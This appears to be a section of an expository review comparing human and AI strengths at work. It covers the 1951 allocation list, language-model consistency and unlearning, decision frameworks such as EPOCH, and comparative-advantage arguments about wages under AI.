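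The third part of judgment is answering for the result. After a wrong diagnosis, a physician may have to explain the decision to the family, defend it in court or give up a licence. The physician remains liable even if a machine is more accurate, and greater accuracy does not enable the machine to do any of these things. People assign this responsibility through law and custom, and they can change it. Saying that humans are "better at" it treats an institutional role as a skill.

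In 1951 one experienced controller did all three, so the single word "judgment" was good enough. A hospital that uses a diagnostic AI may have a machine estimate, a committee set the spending limit and a physician sign the record. The claim that humans are better at judgment doesn't help determine whether that arrangement is sensible.

### Speed, force and simultaneous work

Machines are still better than people on the item about speed and force. In experiments that the 1951 plan cites, blindfolded and disoriented pilots who were suddenly shown their instruments took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft. The controller in a car's airbag determines whether to fire within a few hundredths of a second. That controller is a programmed machine. A large language model would be too slow to replace it, since it can take several seconds to produce a sentence and minutes to work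 through a hard problem. Machines in general still respond to signals faster than people, but some of the most capable ones are slower.

Machines are also still better at doing many things at once, though for a new reason. Fitts and his co-authors wrote that the only way round the limits of one person's attention was to add more people. A language model also generates one stretch of text at a time, but its owner can run thousands of copies at once on different tasks, so the comparison is now between one person and a workforce. Adding a copy takes computing power and no further training, whereas training another air traffic controller takes years. But copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a mistake that one makes on a certain kind of case is likely to recur across all of them, while a thousand people would make more varied mistakes.

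### Routine work

The 1951 plan credited machines with fewer errors in routine work and more uniform responses. This is still true of a payroll program, which applies the same rule to every employee every month, but a language model doing the payroll might not apply the rule consistently.

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, partly by design. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can have the software always choose the most likely piece, but the answers may still differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. On a busy server, the order may depend on what other requests the machine is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, that tiny change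 can affect which one is chosen, and all the text after it may then differ. Engineers can prevent this, but usually the system then runs more slowly.

Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same request might be unsuited to routine work, because routine cases are similar but not identical. Two invoices for the same amount may differ in layout or wording. An accounting program reads the amount from a fixed field and ignores everything else, but nothing guarantees that such differences won't affect a trained model's answer.

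Average scores don't show how serious this is. Stanford HAI reports that agents fail roughly one in three attempts on structured tests. An agent with that score might complete the same two-thirds of the tasks every time and never complete the rest. A firm could then find out which tasks the agent can do and hand them over. Or the agent might complete any given task two times out of three, in which case its chance of five successes in a row is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. Only the first agent would be suitable for routine work. Testers can tell the two apart by running each task many times.

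People are inconsistent too, and they get bored, so a model may still be more uniform than a tired clerk. But the entry no longer holds for every machine, because some machines are not uniform. A common remedy is to have a model write an ordinary program for the routine job. Once someone has tested the program, it can run every month without the model.

### Erasure

The list assigned brief storage to machines because people have trouble forgetting on demand. A language model's context, the text of the current conversation, is similar to this short-term store. When the software deletes that text, the next conversation starts without it, unless the product has saved notes elsewhere. Within a conversation, erasure is less certain. If a user tells the model to disregard an earlier paragraph, the paragraph remains in its input and may still influence the answer.

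What the model learned in training is much harder to remove. Suppose a patient's medical record was in the training text by mistake and the hospital wants it gone. If the record were in a database, an administrator could delete one row. But training on the record made small changes to a vast number of weights, and training on everything else changed the same weights, so no particular weight holds the record. The only method certain to work is to retrain the model from scratch without the record, which is extremely expensive for a large model.

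Researchers in machine unlearning look for methods that need less computation, such as training the model further so that it stops producing the unwanted material. But a model may stop producing a fact while its weights still contain enough to reconstruct it, and a differently worded question or a little more training on related text can bring the fact back. Training a model to forget may also damage knowledge that the developers wanted to keep. Margondai and colleagues point out that models tend to lose older abilities when developers update them in sequence, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

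Strictly speaking, this does not contradict the 1951 entry, which was about short-term storage. But the entry matters to designers mostly because of the word "completely". A designer who relied on that word and put confidential records into a model's training data would have made a mistake that is hard to undo.

### Deduction and arithmetic

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the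 Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The human baseline here is 167 years of attempts by mathematicians.

The list already assigned this item to machines, and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis greatly extends what it covers. The 1951 plan assumed that a machine could examine every possible deduction, but a problem like this one has infinitely many, so a person or machine must choose which to pursue. Programmed machines were always good at checking deductions, but humans had still done most of the choosing. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

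The proof needed both kinds of machine. Claude is a trained model and can produce an invalid step that looks convincing. Lean's checker is a programmed machine that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules, so it would have rejected an invalid step from Claude. An unreliable searcher can therefore produce a reliable result, as long as a checker exists. The 1951 caution that somebody must build in the postulates still holds. People had to make sure that the statement proved in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, because the checker would also have accepted a valid proof of a different statement.

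Trained models can also reason well without a checker. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points, which was officially certified as gold-medal standard. Margondai and colleagues note that it worked in ordinary language on new problems, within the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, Google's systems scored 28 points after experts translated the problems into formal language and the computers ran for days.

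The 1951 entry included computation under deduction, but a language model can now be good at deduction and still make mistakes in arithmetic. The size of 4,837 × 6,291, about 30 million, is easy to estimate, and the last digit must be 7 because 7 × 1 = 7. A model that combined an estimate with a last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59, would get both of these right. But the middle digits of the answer, 30,429,567, depend on a series of carries, and an approximate method can easily get one of them wrong. A model does much better when it writes out the intermediate steps, as people do on paper, but each digit it writes is still a prediction that may be wrong. A pocket calculator gets the answer right every time, so even a model that can help prove difficult theorems should use one for arithmetic.

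## New lists proposed for knowledge work and organisational decisions

Most of the eleven statements in the 1951 list, such as the one about detecting faint light, are of little use to a bank deciding whether to lend someone money. None of them covers understanding another person, choosing between conflicting aims or explaining a refusal. Since 2018 several researchers, many of them at business schools, have kept the method of comparing humans with machines but written new entries for office work.

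### Lists built around decisions

Jarrahi (2018), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, sorted organisational decisions by what makes them hard. A decision is complex when many variables bear on it. It is uncertain when information about the options or their results is missing, and equivocal when people interpret the same situation differently, often because their interests conflict. Jarrahi assigned complexity to AI because of its computing power and analytical approach, and uncertainty and equivocality to people because they can be more holistic and intuitive.

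A retailer choosing a site for a new shop faces all three difficulties. It has rents and sales figures for hundreds of streets, it doesn't know whether a rival will open next door, and its directors disagree about whether the shop should make a profit or advertise the brand. Jarrahi advised using AI to support the people who make such decisions, not to replace them.

Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, compared human and AI decisions on five dimensions. Ariño (2025), in *How I use artificial intelligence to make better decisions in business*, turned these into questions for managers. Most of the examples below are Ariño's.

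| Question | Favours AI | Favours people |
|---|---|---|
| How precisely can someone state the objective? | Planning a delivery route | Managing a crisis |
| Must someone be able to explain the decision? | No, as when recommending a product | Yes, as when dismissing an employee |
| How many alternatives are there? | Thousands of possible prices | A few possible acquisitions |
| How soon must the decision come? | Approving a payment in milliseconds | Any decision that leaves time to think |
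| How often does the decision recur? | Adjusting stock every day | Changing the company's strategy |

The answers lead to one of three structures. A firm can delegate the whole decision to AI, as airlines do with ticket prices. People and AI can also decide in sequence. For example, software flags possible fraud and analysts review it, or managers draw up options and the AI ranks them. Or the firm can combine separate human and AI opinions. Ariño recommends this for choosing a chief executive, with the AI as one more adviser that never makes the final decision.

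This is more useful than two columns because it covers how the parts of a decision fit together. But the questions can conflict, and they are not weighted. A bank has milliseconds to approve a card payment, which favours AI, but may later have to explain a refusal, which favours people. Ariño mentions a chauffeur-driven car company that had to reinstate several drivers because it had let an algorithm dismiss them and its managers could not explain why.

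*Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) uses the distinction in psychology between system 1 thinking, which is fast, automatic and emotional, and system 2 thinking, which is slow, deliberate and rule-following. Dellermann and colleagues considered people superior in many settings that need system 1, because people are flexible, creative and empathic. They considered machines better at repetitive work on large amounts of data, at weighing many factors consistently and at recognising complex patterns, although the 1951 list had counted perceiving patterns as a human strength.

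Their example of human flexibility is the "broken-leg" case. A statistical model might predict that someone who goes to the cinema every Friday will go this Friday, but a friend who knows the person has just broken a leg will predict otherwise.

Dellermann and colleagues recommended hybrid intelligence, in which people and AI achieve better results together than either could alone and keep improving by learning from each other. Achieving better results together than alone is the standard of complementarity, which the team detecting fake hotel reviews did not meet.

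This list and Jarrahi's appear to give opposite advice on uncertainty. Jarrahi left uncertainty to people, while Dellermann and colleagues cite research going back to 1954 in which even very simple statistical formulas outperformed human experts at predictions under uncertainty. Both can be right, because a formula needs a record of similar past cases and Jarrahi was writing about decisions where information is missing. But a manager who knew only that a decision was "uncertain" could not tell which advice to follow.

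### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, has just two entries, prediction and judgment. They treat AI as an improvement in prediction, which means estimating what is or will be the case. They define judgment as working out the payoffs, meaning how good or bad each result of each action would be. In their model, a person chooses between a risky action, whose payoff depends on the state of the world, and a safe action that always pays the same.

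A loan fits this model. Let *p* be the probability that the applicant repays, *G* the bank's gain if that happens and *L* its loss if it doesn't. Refusing the loan brings neither. The bank should lend when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If a repaid loan earns £1,000 and an unpaid one costs £6,000, the bank should lend only to applicants whose chance of repaying is above 6,000/7,000, or about 86%.

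Now suppose the directors decide that a first loan to someone banks have always turned away is worth another £1,000 to them. *G* becomes £2,000, the threshold falls to 75%, and the same applicant gets the loan, although the prediction is still 80%. A better model could make that prediction more accurate, but the directors would still have to decide how much the loan is worth to them.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, add that people need to exercise judgment when nobody can write the objective as code. They also show that better prediction by AI makes some kinds of human judgment more valuable and others less valuable.

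If the bank could predict perfectly who would repay, it would lend to all of those people and nobody else, and the directors' extra £1,000 would no longer affect any decision. But it would become more important to judge whether a loan harms borrowers who do repay it, for instance by going without heating, because a bank with poor predictions would have refused many of them anyway.

### Lists that start from human abilities

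Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of the MIT Sloan School of Management worked from the human side. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), they explain that they began by asking which human capabilities AI does not easily replicate. Their answer has five groups, whose initials spell EPOCH:

- Empathy, including skill in dealing with other people's emotions
- Presence, which covers meeting in person and building networks
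- Opinion, which covers moral and other judgments
- Creativity, together with the ability to imagine what does not exist
- Hope, which covers having a vision and leading others towards it

Loaiza and Rigobon (2025), in *The Limits of AI in Financial Services*, derive the list from a mathematical description of AI. They describe current models as universal approximators, which build a complicated function out of many simple ones and fit it to data. They argue that such models have trouble when data are scarce or when they must extrapolate far beyond the data. For example, a straight line fitted to children's heights up to the age of twelve would predict that forty-year-olds are over three metres tall. They also name three further difficulties: several outcomes may be acceptable, the aim may be a relationship rather than a recommendation, and people may act on beliefs that differ from the measured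 probabilities.

In finance, they would use AI to forecast cash needs, assess credit risk and detect money laundering. They would have people do the work that depends on trust, bring in those whom banks have shut out, and innovate far beyond existing examples. They expect this division of work to change jobs rather than eliminate them, just as bank tellers' jobs changed when cash machines arrived.

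Margondai and colleagues looked for test results on which people still led, instead of starting from a theory. They found human advantages in five areas: staying reliable over long tasks, handling genuinely new problems, knowing when one is wrong, learning from few examples, and acting in the physical world. They recommend having people specify the work, handle exceptions, evaluate results and take responsibility for them, and openly automating the rest.

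Margondai and colleagues also divide judgment into setting preferences and verification. Setting preferences means deciding what counts as success, which is close to what the economists mean by judgment. Verification is the skill of telling whether an output is good. They suspect that this skill fades without practice, which none of the other lists accounts for.

### One loan application under two lists

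Suppose a bank receives thousands of applications a month for small personal loans. One comes from a woman who has always paid her rent and bills in cash, so she has no credit record. Two of the lists would divide the bank's work as follows.

| Step | Shrestha and colleagues | Loaiza and Rigobon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the chance of repayment for someone with a long credit record | AI | AI |
| Estimate it for the woman with no record | AI | A person |
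| Decide how much risk the bank should take | People | People |
| Explain a refusal | A person, unless the model is simple enough to explain | A person |

Under the five dimensions, AI should estimate repayment, because the objective is precise, the decision recurs constantly and customers want a quick answer. The number of alternatives is the only dimension that gives no reason to automate, since the bank can only lend or refuse. None of the dimensions concerns how much the bank knows about an applicant, so the woman's application goes through the same model as everyone else's.

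Under EPOCH, her application goes to a person. Loaiza and Rigobon write that AI "fail[s] terribly" at financial inclusion because there is little data on the people whom banks have excluded. They compare two MIT applicants. One has a grade average of 4.2, wealthy parents and a private education. The other has a 4.1 average, works weekends and has a single mother with two jobs. An admissions officer might reasonably choose the second applicant despite his lower grades.

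This argument combines a payoff with a prediction that the second student is more talented than the grades suggest or, at the bank, that the woman is more likely to repay than a model would estimate. A bank could test whether its loan officers predict repayment better than the model by recording both sets of estimates, lending to a random sample of people without credit records, and seeing who repaid. The sample would have to be random because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Loaiza and Rigobon report no such test. Their point about small datasets is stronger against a scoring model trained only on past loans than against a language model, which can read a page about the woman's job and rent and interpret it using everything else it has learned.

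Giving a first loan to someone without a credit record promotes equality of opportunity, which Loaiza and Rigobon think is worth pursuing even when the statistics favour refusing the loan. More data cannot settle whether it is worth pursuing, so people have to decide, but they don't have to decide separately for each applicant. Once the directors have valued a first loan at an extra £1,000, software can apply the lower threshold to everyone without a record. A person needs to look at an application only if something about it matters that nobody could write into the rule.

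### What the entries rest on

Several entries recur across the lists, but the researchers who include them offer different grounds.

| Left to people | Who lists it | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals and weighing outcomes | Jarrahi; Agrawal and colleagues; Loaiza and Rigobon; Margondai and colleagues | Mostly definition and economic theory |
| Creativity or handling novelty | Dellermann and colleagues; Loaiza and Rigobon; Margondai and colleagues | Psychological theory, the mathematics of fitting functions, and test scores |
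| Intuition | Jarrahi; Dellermann and colleagues; Rigobon | Psychological theory |
| Empathy | Dellermann and colleagues; Loaiza and Rigobon | Psychological theory and examples |
| Physical presence or action | Loaiza and Rigobon; Margondai and colleagues | Clients' trust in people, and tests of robots |

Judgment is the most common entry on these lists and has the least to do with measurement. Agrawal and colleagues define it as working out the payoffs, which is part of every decision, and this definition would stay the same however capable machines became.

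Only Margondai and colleagues rely mainly on comparative scores. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, typically in a little over two minutes. The leading models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. In a simulated software company, the best agents completed about 30% of 175 office tasks without help.

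When models were asked how sure they were of their answers, they mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, whether or not the answers were right. A well-calibrated model would be right about 80% of the time when it said it was 80% sure.

Neither these results nor those for the office tasks include a measured human score. Margondai and colleagues set the human score for the office tasks at 100% because people routinely do such work, but people also fail many of the ordinary computer tasks in OSWorld. The scores also become outdated quickly, and Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that several of the gaps narrowed or closed while they were writing.

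EPOCH also has quantitative support, but it comes from employment data. According to MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI’s shortcomings*, Loaiza and Rigobon grouped about 19,000 task descriptions from an American database of occupations into 750 clusters. They scored each cluster for its risk of automation, its potential for augmentation and its reliance on EPOCH capabilities, and compared the scores with changes in employment from 2016 to 2024. Employment grew where reliance on EPOCH capabilities was high, most of all for hope, then for opinion. A separate MIT Sloan release (2025) adds that tasks new to the database in 2024 relied more on these capabilities than older tasks did.

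An EPOCH score indicates how much a task seems to need empathy or imagination, not whether a person supplies it better than a machine. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) notes that a language model assigned the scores. This is a reasonable way to sort thousands of task descriptions, but neither people nor machines were tested on the tasks.

The employment figures are also weak evidence about AI, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, when most of the period had passed. Wong cites earlier research showing that between 1980 and 2012, employment and pay grew faster in American occupations that demand social skills than in others. The growth that Loaiza and Rigobon found may be a continuation of that trend.

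### Empathy, creativity and intuition in language models

Language models' results on empathy tests depend on the kind of empathy measured. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, separates cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is closer to feeling it too. The review cites work by Williams and Rosman, who found that both small and large models did well on cognitive tasks but showed less affective empathy than human participants. Another comparison found that GPT-4 reproduced the human pattern of the two kinds at a lower overall level, while a Llama-3 model did not reproduce the pattern.

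This partly supports EPOCH's empathy entry, in which AI may detect emotions but only people can share an experience. But the tests favour models that write at length, because raters tend to judge longer replies as more empathetic whatever they contain. Nearly all the tests also use only text, so they give no credit for skills such as a loan officer's ability to notice an applicant's voice shaking.

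Wong expects people to keep their advantage in such work because language models learn from records, and no record contains what a teacher senses at the moment a pupil stops listening. More computing power would not help, because nobody has the missing data. This is a better argument than simply declaring empathy human, since it identifies what the machine lacks. However, it holds only if the unrecorded part affects the result. Models learned enough from written records to do well on cognitive empathy, and cameras and microphones can record much of what a teacher sees and hears.

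The case for listing creativity as a human strength has proved weaker. Dellermann and colleagues themselves describe how AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, made highly creative moves that expert players had not imagined. They also quote a world champion who said that players now felt freer to try new styles. In 2023 Koivisto and Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a rope or a box. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, though the best human ideas matched or beat them.

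Results for research ideas were more mixed. In 2024 Si, Yang and Hashimoto had experts compare ideas from a language model and from human researchers without knowing the source of each, and the experts rated the model's ideas as more novel. In a follow-up, researchers spent months carrying out ideas of both kinds. Ratings of the model's ideas then fell much more than ratings of the human ideas, and the model's lead disappeared. The models date from 2024, but the comparison still shows that an idea's novelty on paper is a poor guide to its worth.

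Loaiza and Rigobon argue that an approximator working far from its data produces mostly "randomness without purpose". That may describe a single guess, but a machine can make many guesses and keep the good ones if something can check them. AlphaGo could check its moves by playing games to the end, and a computer could check every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. A painting has no such check, because its success depends on what people come to admire. "Creativity" therefore covers both work in which machines have surpassed human experts and work in which people don't agree on how to judge success.

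Workers' ratings also separate creativity from the rest of EPOCH. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), the tasks most exposed to AI were those that workers associated with new ideas and personal agency, while tasks that relied on empathy, relationships or being present in person were less exposed. This suggests that a firm should not expect all five groups to remain human work, although a task's exposure to AI is not the same as AI's ability to do it.

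Intuition is the hardest of the three to measure, and the lists that include it report no direct test of it in language models. *The EPOCH of AI* (Rigobon, 2026) still includes both intuition and gut feeling. If intuition means experts' unaided forecasts, the research that Dellermann and colleagues cite has compared these with formulas for seventy years, and the formulas are usually more accurate. If it means fast, automatic thinking whose steps the thinker cannot report, a language model that answers at once is closer to that than to the rule-following of system 2. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, did not report the method it had used to add two numbers. The remaining human advantage is often information. The friend in the broken-leg case predicts better because they know about the leg, and anyone could type that into the model.

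### The reply that the lists describe roles

Defenders of these lists can reply that test scores are irrelevant, because an office list describes who should fill each role, not who would score higher. Organisations often assign roles for reasons other than skill. For example, an outside auditor checks a company's accounts because the auditor is independent, even if the finance director is the better accountant.

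*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports this reply. It argues that language models can produce outputs that readers often cannot distinguish from human judgments, but that the process producing them is not judgment. The differences it names include experience, motivation, causal understanding and values. On this view, a bank that wants someone to take responsibility for a refusal does not get that from a model, even if the model's refusals read just as well. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, also observe that AI, unlike a human teammate, cannot be entirely responsible for a decision. Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that its chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger wrong fare information.

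Jarrahi's more recent *Designing for human-AI symbiosis* also gives advice about roles. It still lists contextual judgment, ethical reasoning, tacit knowledge and the ability to revise goals as human strengths, and scale, speed, pattern recognition and consistency as strengths of AI. But it also recommends that people keep doing some tasks so that they develop the judgment they will need in five years. That is a reason to give a junior analyst work that a machine already does better.

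For other tasks, Jarrahi recommends having people and AI work in parallel, and cites a Swedish breast-screening trial. Two radiologists and an AI read the same images without seeing one another's conclusions, and any case that one of them flagged went to a discussion. This revealed disagreements without anyone first having to decide which reader was best.

The reply works well for Agrawal and colleagues, who never treated judgment as a score, and for much of Jarrahi's later advice. It does not work for EPOCH as Loaiza and Rigobon present it, because they ask which capabilities AI will "never be able to substitute". Any answer to that question is a prediction about ability, which tests can contradict. The reply also does not work for the five advantages that Margondai and colleagues drew from test results.

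Even a role requires some ability from the person who fills it. An auditor who cannot read a balance sheet gives no protection, however independent they are. A bank that has a loan officer review the model's refusals needs to know whether the officer can recognise a wrong one. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes a more systematic way to reintroduce measurement. An organisation describes the cognitive capabilities a task requires, testers measure an AI system on the same capabilities, and the organisation compares the two profiles. When a new model arrives, only the model's profile has to change. A bank could use such profiles to find out whether a model reads accounts well enough, but it would still have to decide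 on other grounds who signs a loan refusal.

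## The view that work should be divided by comparative advantage

The 1951 list and most of its successors sort tasks by who does them better. This is little help once a machine does everything better. A law firm that owned such a machine and followed a list would give it all the work and leave its lawyers idle, even if the machine did not have time to finish it. Supporters of comparative advantage would ask what each party must stop doing to take on a task, and give the task to the party that gives up less.

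David Ricardo worked out the principle of comparative advantage in 1817 to explain trade between countries. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) applies it to work in factories and offices. Charles Babbage, who designed a forerunner of the computer, saw that a factory wastes the skill of a man who can earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles if it has him turn a wheel, which someone else will do for sixpence. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, applied the term to computers. He thought people kept their greatest comparative advantage in flexible problem-solving, in the flexible use of their senses and hands, and in using their legs to take these abilities over rough ground. A year earlier, *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a RAND Corporation paper, had argued that as programmers solved the technical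 problems, the choice between person and computer would depend less on what was technically possible and more on economics.

Simon's version is still close to a capability list, because it names abilities but not what people or machines give up by using them. Langlois added that building narrow machines would probably continue to make economic sense, leaving people the work that needs judgment or everyday perception. Language models have made that less likely, since one model can attempt both a contract review and an interview with a client. To divide those two jobs by comparative advantage, a firm needs to estimate how much of one job the model and a person would each give up by doing the other.

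### A machine that is better at both jobs

Take a law firm with these two kinds of work, and assume for now that the machine and the lawyer do them equally well.

| | Contract reviews in an hour | Client interviews in an hour | Reviews given up for one interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 12 | 5 |
| Person | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The machine is 20 times as fast as the lawyer at reviews and 6 times as fast at interviews, so it has an absolute advantage in both. But an interview takes the machine as long as 5 reviews, and takes the lawyer only as long as 1.5. The lawyer therefore has the comparative advantage in interviews and should do them.

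Suppose the firm has one machine and one lawyer, each working eight hours a day, and needs 16 interviews done in a day. If the machine does the interviews, it spends 80 minutes on them and reviews 400 contracts in the rest of the day, while the lawyer reviews 24, for a total of 424. If the lawyer does the interviews, they take the whole day, and the machine reviews 480 contracts, which is 56 more.

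A two-column list cannot produce this answer because it shows whether the human or the machine is better at each task, but not by how much. The lawyer should take the task where the machine's lead is smaller, but the list would have the same entry, "machine", for both tasks.

The two parties need not specialise completely. If the firm needed 30 interviews, the lawyer could do only 16, and the machine would have to do the other 14 in addition to the reviews. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) points out that people often misread Ricardo on this. In Ricardo's example, with two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise, and a much larger country may produce both.

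The best division of work can also change while the lawyer's abilities stay the same. If a new version of the machine could do 48 interviews an hour, each interview would take it only as long as 1.25 reviews, and the lawyer should switch to reviewing contracts, provided the gain covered the cost of reorganising. If the new version instead reviewed 120 contracts an hour, each interview would take it as long as 10 reviews. The case for a human interviewer would be stronger than before, although the machine would be no worse at interviewing.

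### When the firm can rent more machine time

So far the firm has had one machine, which was busy all day. If the firm can instead rent as much machine time as it likes for $6 an hour, a machine interview costs 50 cents and a machine review costs 10 cents. An hour of the lawyer's time then saves the firm $1 if the lawyer interviews and 30 cents if the lawyer reviews contracts. Interviewing is still the lawyer's comparative advantage, but the firm has no reason to pay more than $1 an hour for it.

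In an hour, the lawyer does two interviews that would take the machine ten minutes in total, so the lawyer's hour is worth a sixth of a machine-hour. If the firm has only one machine and each extra review earns the firm $5, a machine-hour is worth $300 and the lawyer's hour is worth $50. If anyone can rent a machine for $6 an hour, the lawyer's hour is worth $1, though the lawyer is just as skilled.

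### Handovers and errors

Even a lawyer with nothing else to do may not be worth using if handing over the work takes too long. Each interview the lawyer does saves the machine five minutes, but the machine may have to write a briefing beforehand and read the lawyer's notes afterwards. If this takes more than five minutes, the machine should do the interview itself. The limit falls to three and a half minutes if the lawyer would otherwise be reviewing contracts, because half an hour of reviewing would have saved the machine a minute and a half.

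The lawyer's handover time matters less while the machine is the scarce resource. As long as an interview and its write-up took the lawyer less than 100 minutes, the lawyer would give up fewer reviews than the machine would.

Faster machines make handovers harder to justify. A version ten times as fast at both jobs could do 600 reviews or 120 interviews an hour. An interview would still take it as long as five reviews, so the comparative advantage would be unchanged. But the lawyer would save the machine only 30 seconds per interview, and almost any briefing takes longer than that. Under the principle, the firm should still use a human interviewer if handovers took no time, but in practice it would stop using one.

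Differences in quality can outweigh all of this. Suppose that missing an important fact in an interview costs the firm $400 on average, and that the machine misses one in 2% of interviews and the lawyer in 1%. The expected loss per interview is then $8 for the machine and $4 for the lawyer. With machine time at $6 an hour, each interview the lawyer does saves $4 in errors and 50 cents in machine time, so an hour of the lawyer's interviewing is worth $9.

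If the error rates were reversed, the lawyer would save 50 cents in machine time and cost $4 in extra errors. The firm would lose $7 an hour even if the lawyer worked for free. But if an hour of machine time were worth $300, the firm would still want the lawyer, because the five minutes saved would be worth $25. So the weaker party has something useful to do only when the time it frees is worth more than its mistakes cost.

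### Noah Smith's case and its limits

People often conflate the claim that the most gets done when people do some of the work with the claim that they can live well on the pay. The first claim follows from arithmetic, as long as machine time is limited and handovers and errors cause little loss. The second depends on what machine time is worth across the whole economy.

The best-known argument for both comes from the economics writer Noah Smith. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. AI needs computing power, which people do not. However much computing power the world builds, the supply at any moment is limited, so using it for one purpose means giving up another.

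In Smith's example, a given amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computing as a doctor would therefore lose $1,000 of engineering value, so the human should see the patient even though the AI is five times better at it. Smith adds that if AI made society very rich, people might readily pay $2,000 for the appointment.

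The example holds only if no one can buy more computing at a low price. If the computing for another appointment cost $50, a patient could buy an appointment worth $1,000 and come out $950 ahead. An appointment with the human doctor is worth only $200, so the patient would do worse with the human even if the human charged nothing.

Some readers expected computing to become that cheap. Smith replied that abundance would not matter, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. But the price of computing depends on the least valuable use that still gets any, because that is the use a new buyer has to outbid. As supply grows, the most valuable uses are met first and additional computing goes to less important ones. A 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics website, has the same problem. It argued that radiologists would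 keep the work of talking to patients because the computing needed for that could be reading thousands of other scans, but this holds only while there are scans waiting.

How scarce computing will be depends partly on engineering. According to the Econlib essay, the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. The essay argues that such falls cannot continue, because even transistors as small as a single carbon atom would offer only about another 140-fold improvement. But much of the progress has come from software, so prices could keep falling after transistors stop shrinking. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, report that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training computation, while more efficient hardware contributed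 a factor of 45.

Thompson and colleagues nevertheless expect computing to be a constraint. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, and algorithms have theoretical limits too. They cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. A general-purpose model spreads its development cost over many more tasks than a vision system does, so the estimate may not apply to it.

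Smith's argument also depends on AI being limited by a resource that people don't need themselves, such as computing power, rather than one they do, such as energy or land. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but they were replaced because the land for stables and the labour of looking after them had become more valuable for other purposes. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into profitable computing, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith thinks governments would prevent this. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he wrote that it could be read as advocating some restriction on data centres, so that they never take too much of the land and energy people need.

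### What people would earn

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, applies the argument to an extreme case in a mathematical model. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, which the economy must keep expanding in order to grow. Other work is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests crafts and hospitality as possible examples of supplementary work.

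In the long run computers do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human. Wages for people who compete with computers settle at

wage = value of a unit of computing × units of computing needed to replicate the person's work.

If someone can do several kinds of work, the kind that would take the most computing to automate sets the wage. The same calculation applied in the law firm, where the lawyer's hour was worth a sixth of a machine-hour because interviews save more machine time than reviews do. The supplementary work that stays human pays even less than the computing needed to replace it would cost, because firms would automate it if it paid more.

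In the model, as Smith argues, wages do not fall to zero, because using computing always has a cost. Contrary to his argument, the value of a unit of computing does not rise for ever. When the supply of computing limits automation, the value of each unit falls and then levels off as the supply grows. Wages therefore stop rising while output goes on growing with the supply of computing, and workers' share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, or at most about 10²⁸ for the whole population. Computers might reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run.

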